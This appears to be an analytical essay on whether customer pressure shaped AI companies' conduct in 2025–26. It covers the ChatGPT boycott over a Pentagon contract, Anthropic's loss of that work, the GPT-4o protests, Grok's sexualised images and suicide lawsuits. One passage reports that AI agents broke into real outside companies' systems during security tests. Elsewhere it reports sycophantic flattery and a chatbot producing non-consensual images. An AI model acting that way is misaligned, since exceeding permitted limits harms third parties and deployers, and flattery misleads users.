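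Altman explained the contract changes to employees in an internal post before he shared it on X. This suggests he was worried about losing staff as well as customers. Leading AI researchers are much harder to replace than $20 subscribers, and many such researchers could easily have found a job at Anthropic. Lawyers and policy experts were also criticising the contract in detail, while most people who uninstalled the app had given no reason. The March wording directly addressed the experts' complaint about purchased data.

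Customers may still have had some influence. OpenAI changed the terms before most people who cancelled would have stopped paying, since a cancelled subscription usually runs to the end of the month. Any influence they had therefore came through OpenAI's fear of further losses or through bad publicity.

By June, QuitGPT said that 700,000 people had pledged to cancel ChatGPT, according to Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026). If all of them had been paying $20 a month and kept their promise, OpenAI would have lost roughly $168 million a year. That is less than 1% of its revenue, but more than the original Pentagon contract, which was worth up to $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year.

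But many of those people were probably using the free version, and people who promise to leave often stay. If 45% followed through, the rate among Reddit users who threatened to leave in 2023, the loss would be about $76 million. At the 20% rate found among users who announced they were leaving X, it would be $34 million. The Pentagon deal could also lead to much larger government contracts.

OpenAI seems to have given up little by making the concession. A Pentagon official told Axios that the added language showed the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place", which suggests that the Pentagon did not think it was giving up much. OpenAI also kept the deal that the protesters wanted it to abandon. On 17 March, Reuters reported that OpenAI had signed another contract to sell its models to defence and other government agencies through Amazon's cloud business.

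### How long the effect lasted

The rise in uninstalls shrank within about two months. Futurism cites Sensor Tower data showing that ChatGPT uninstalls were up 413% year over year in March 2026 and 132% in April.

These figures overstate how much more likely each user was to leave, because ChatGPT grew from about 500 million weekly users in spring 2025 to more than 900 million a year later. That growth would have raised uninstalls by about 80% even if users had been no more dissatisfied. Adjusted for it, the uninstall rate was nearly three times the previous year's in March but only about 30% higher in April. The adjustment is crude because weekly users include people who never installed the app.

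ChatGPT also kept attracting new users. Futurism reports that ChatGPT's downloads were 14% higher than a year earlier, while Claude's had risen about 1,000% from a much lower level. By June, ChatGPT had become the fastest app to reach one billion monthly users, according to TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026). Caswell (2026) reports in *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* that QuitGPT was still campaigning in June.

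ChatGPT's growth doesn't prove that the boycott had no effect, because it might have grown faster without one. Futurism also reports that OpenAI missed its target of one billion weekly users, but the boycott can't explain this because the deadline was the end of 2025, two months before the boycott.

OpenAI's planned pricing changes would also have hidden many of the cancellations. Futurism describes a forecast in which the number of people on the $20 plan falls by about 80% to nine million during 2026, while 112 million people take a new $8 plan. That implies a fall of some 36 million subscribers on the $20 plan. Even if all 700,000 people who pledged to cancel had been on that plan, they would have made up about 2% of that fall.

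Surveys give a better idea of whether people kept using Claude after installing it. The research group Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos asked three separate samples of US adults which AI services they had used in the past week.

| Survey dates in 2026 | Respondents | Used Claude in the past week | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–5 March | 2,021 | 3.0% | 2.4% to 3.6% |
| 13–15 March | 2,028 | 4.4% | 3.7% to 5.2% |
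| 3–5 April | 1,020 | 4.3% | 3.4% to 5.4% |

Claude's rise of 1.4 percentage points between the first two surveys would be nearly four million adults. Its usage was about the same in April, so it seems to have kept most of the gain for at least a few weeks. But only 50 to 90 people in each survey used Claude. Epoch AI found a statistically significant upward trend only for Claude, and that result was borderline and would not remain significant after correcting for having tested ten services.

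All three surveys also took place after the boycott began, so they can't show how many people used Claude before Anthropic's refusal. Epoch AI didn't ask why people used Claude. Someone who tried Claude for a week but kept using ChatGPT every day would be counted the same way as someone who had switched.

### Other reasons for Claude's growth

Claude was becoming more popular before the dispute. According to Lee, it ranked 124th in Apple's US app chart on 28 January and had climbed about 100 places by 22 February, four days before Amodei's refusal. The dispute may explain its rise from the top 30 to first place, but not the earlier climb.

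New models are one likely reason. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February and Sonnet 4.6 on 17 February, and in the card data reported by 凤凰网, switching to a provider rose by about a quarter in the month of a major release. Anthropic also ran Super Bowl commercials on 8 February that mocked advertisements in chatbots. In March it made switching more attractive by offering its memory import tool and temporarily doubling usage limits outside peak hours.

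These causes probably reinforced each other. Trump's attack on Anthropic gave Claude days of free publicity, and people who first heard of Claude that way could then find that it worked well and accepted their saved memories. Better models and advertising explain a gradual climb better than they explain why ChatGPT uninstalls nearly quadrupled in one day, so the boycott is the most likely cause of the sudden departures. Claude's longer growth had several causes.

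Some people who left ChatGPT over military AI moved to another military supplier. Farrant reports that QuitGPT recommended Gemini among its alternatives, but Google also reached a follow-up agreement with the Pentagon for classified networks. The Intercept cites a Wall Street Journal report that the US military used technology from Anthropic, the maker of Claude, to identify targets in Iran despite the ban on the company. A customer who objected only to domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons had a reason to prefer Anthropic, but one who objected to all military use would have had to look outside the leading providers.

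### The customer that punished restrictions

The Pentagon also left a provider over its conduct, and it had far more power than any app user. It threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which would cut the company out of defence work, and to invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to remove its safeguards. Amodei pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was dangerous and the other that it was essential.

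Anthropic could afford to lose the contract, which was worth at most $200 million, or about $100 million a year if spread over two years. Its revenue in February 2026 was running at about $14 billion a year. The supply-chain label was a greater danger because it could also affect Anthropic's sales to military contractors. A customer who cancels Claude withdraws only their own spending, but the Pentagon can stop other companies from using Claude in their work for the department.

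The courts have reached different conclusions about this power. In August, a judge in California called the government's action "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). A month later, an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a separate case over a designation under a different rule. That decision lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and bar its use in the department's work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

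In the appeals court's majority opinion, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing tasks the government considered authorised. A provider needs control over its model to enforce safeguards, but by this reasoning that control can give the Pentagon a legal reason to exclude the provider.

The penalty did not make Anthropic drop its restrictions. But Google, OpenAI and xAI all made deals for classified networks after Anthropic's collapsed. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton School told Nolan that the companies could have stood together but had instead let the government play them off against one another. In this case, a rival ready to replace Anthropic made it easier for a powerful customer to reject the company's safeguards.

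### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT and removed the older model for most users. After the #Keep4o protests, it brought GPT-4o back within days. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzes 1,482 English-language posts from nine days that month. About 27% of the posts expressed emotional attachment to the model and about 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks; some did both. Lai found that people who felt OpenAI had taken away their choice were more likely to frame the dispute as a matter of users' rights.

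The posts came from 381 accounts. Many more people may have complained elsewhere, but the protest was tiny compared with the 700 million people who used ChatGPT each week at the time. OpenAI could also satisfy the protesters easily, since it still had the model and only needed to offer it again.

OpenAI had earlier withdrawn a GPT-4o update for excessive flattery. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that weeks after launching GPT-5, in a discussion of ChatGPT's safety, OpenAI said the new model had reduced "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" compared with GPT-4o. Customers had pressed the company to restore GPT-4o, which by OpenAI's own account was less safe in this respect. Their complaint was still reasonable in some ways, because suddenly removing a model that people depend on can also hurt them.

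A later safety measure became another grievance. In September 2025, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models during a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. OpenAI had announced this system a week after the parents of a teenager who died by suicide sued the company. A more cautious model might help a user in crisis, but a user who had chosen GPT-4o for its warmth could feel they were losing it again.

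OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 after about two weeks' notice, and this time protest did not save it. Wu collected 61,846 posts from the movement between August 2025 and March 2026, so there was still plenty of opposition. But OpenAI said only 0.1% of users were still choosing GPT-4o on a given day. Several lawsuits over users' deaths also involved conversations with the model. Keeping it had become riskier for the company, which had little to lose if the remaining GPT-4o users left.

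OpenAI retired GPT-4o two weeks before the Pentagon boycott, so some people who deleted ChatGPT at the end of February may already have been angry about that.

### Failures that did more direct harm

The boycott and the GPT-4o protests are well known because customers reacted visibly. Judging customer pressure by these cases alone would overstate it, so an assessment also needs to include serious failures, whether or not customers reacted to them.

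In late December 2025, users of X began asking xAI's chatbot Grok to undress people in photographs, and it posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Most of the victims had not asked Grok for anything. Some of Grok's customers were causing the harm, and a stricter model would have been less useful to them.

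There is no sign of a mass departure. The app-tracking firm Apptopia estimated that Grok's share of US chatbot use rose from about 14% in December 2025 to nearly 18% in January 2026. The image tool may have attracted some people, while others may have used Grok because it is built into X. Grok's share could also have risen while many users left, if even more joined.

Governments put more visible pressure on xAI. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and regulators in Britain, the European Union and California opened investigations. On 9 January the company limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, which reduced access but also made the tool a benefit of subscribing. Several days later it said it would stop Grok on X from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes.

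Customers seem to have reacted little to lawsuits over deaths linked to ChatGPT, even though the people harmed were users. In August 2025 the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicide. Seven more lawsuits followed in November, some also over suicides. ChatGPT's weekly users grew from 700 million in August to 800 million in October and more than 900 million by the end of February.

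Most users could believe the lawsuits had nothing to do with them, because they would not have expected to be in the same danger. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The people at greatest risk may also be the least able to compare providers, and some may be strongly attached to the chatbot that is harming them.

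OpenAI introduced parental controls in late September 2025, along with the system that moves sensitive conversations to other models. These were real changes, but they followed a lawsuit, heavy press coverage and an inquiry by the US Federal Trade Commission. Customers leaving is unlikely to have been the main reason, because the number of users was growing by about 100 million in two months.

During security tests in 2026, models from Anthropic, Google and Meta entered the computer systems of real outside companies. OpenAI's agents had done something similar in the attack on Hugging Face. The companies affected were mostly third parties, and ordinary chatbot users would have noticed nothing. Deployers had more reason to worry, because an agent that ignores the limits of a test might also ignore limits on its actions in their own systems.

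The effect on sales is hard to measure. The payment and survey data on Claude described earlier end by July, when Anthropic was disclosing its first three incidents. Gemini was still gaining users in December, so a mass departure from Google is unlikely, though some deployers may still have left. Meta offers its assistant free in apps such as WhatsApp and Instagram, where people stay mainly for their contacts.

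Customers who wanted to leave had little choice of where to go, because each of the leading American alternatives had reported a similar failure. Anthropic changed some of its security practices within about a month of its disclosure and planned an independent review with METR. It may have done so because it feared losing deployers, but it could just as plausibly have been responding to regulators, employees or its own concern about the failure.

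### Comparing the episodes

The table includes the Pentagon's action against Anthropic as a customer response, although Anthropic and its supporters regard the company's restrictions as a safeguard rather than a failure.

| Episode | Alleged failure | Who was harmed or at risk | Customer response | Duration | Provider's change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT boycott, 2026 | Weak limits on military use | People under surveillance or attack | Uninstalls nearly quadrupled in a day | Mostly faded by April | Stronger surveillance terms announced, but the deal continued |
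| Pentagon and Anthropic, 2026 | Refusal to allow two military uses | The Pentagon, by its own account | Contract lost and supply-chain label | Still in force in part after September | Restrictions kept |
| GPT-4o protests, 2025–26 | Removal of a model people liked | Users attached to it or dependent on it | Protest, with departures unknown | Over seven months | Restored within days, then retired |
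| Grok images, 2025–26 | Sexualised images without consent | Mostly women, and some children | US market share rose | No lasting loss visible | Limits on image editing, under pressure from governments |
| ChatGPT lawsuits, from 2025 | Alleged encouragement of suicide | Users and their families | Number of users kept growing | No decline visible | Parental controls and rerouting of sensitive chats |
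| Security incidents, 2026 | Models entered outside systems during tests | Outside companies | No clear measurement | Unknown | New security practices and a planned review at Anthropic |

The severity of the harm does not explain where customers reacted most. The ChatGPT boycott was the only episode in which a rival had publicly refused similar terms the day before. Customers could learn about the problem and the alternative from the same headline, and they could install that alternative, a capable chatbot, for free. After the Grok scandal, people who disliked xAI's conduct also had many other chatbots to choose from, but most of those people had not been using Grok.
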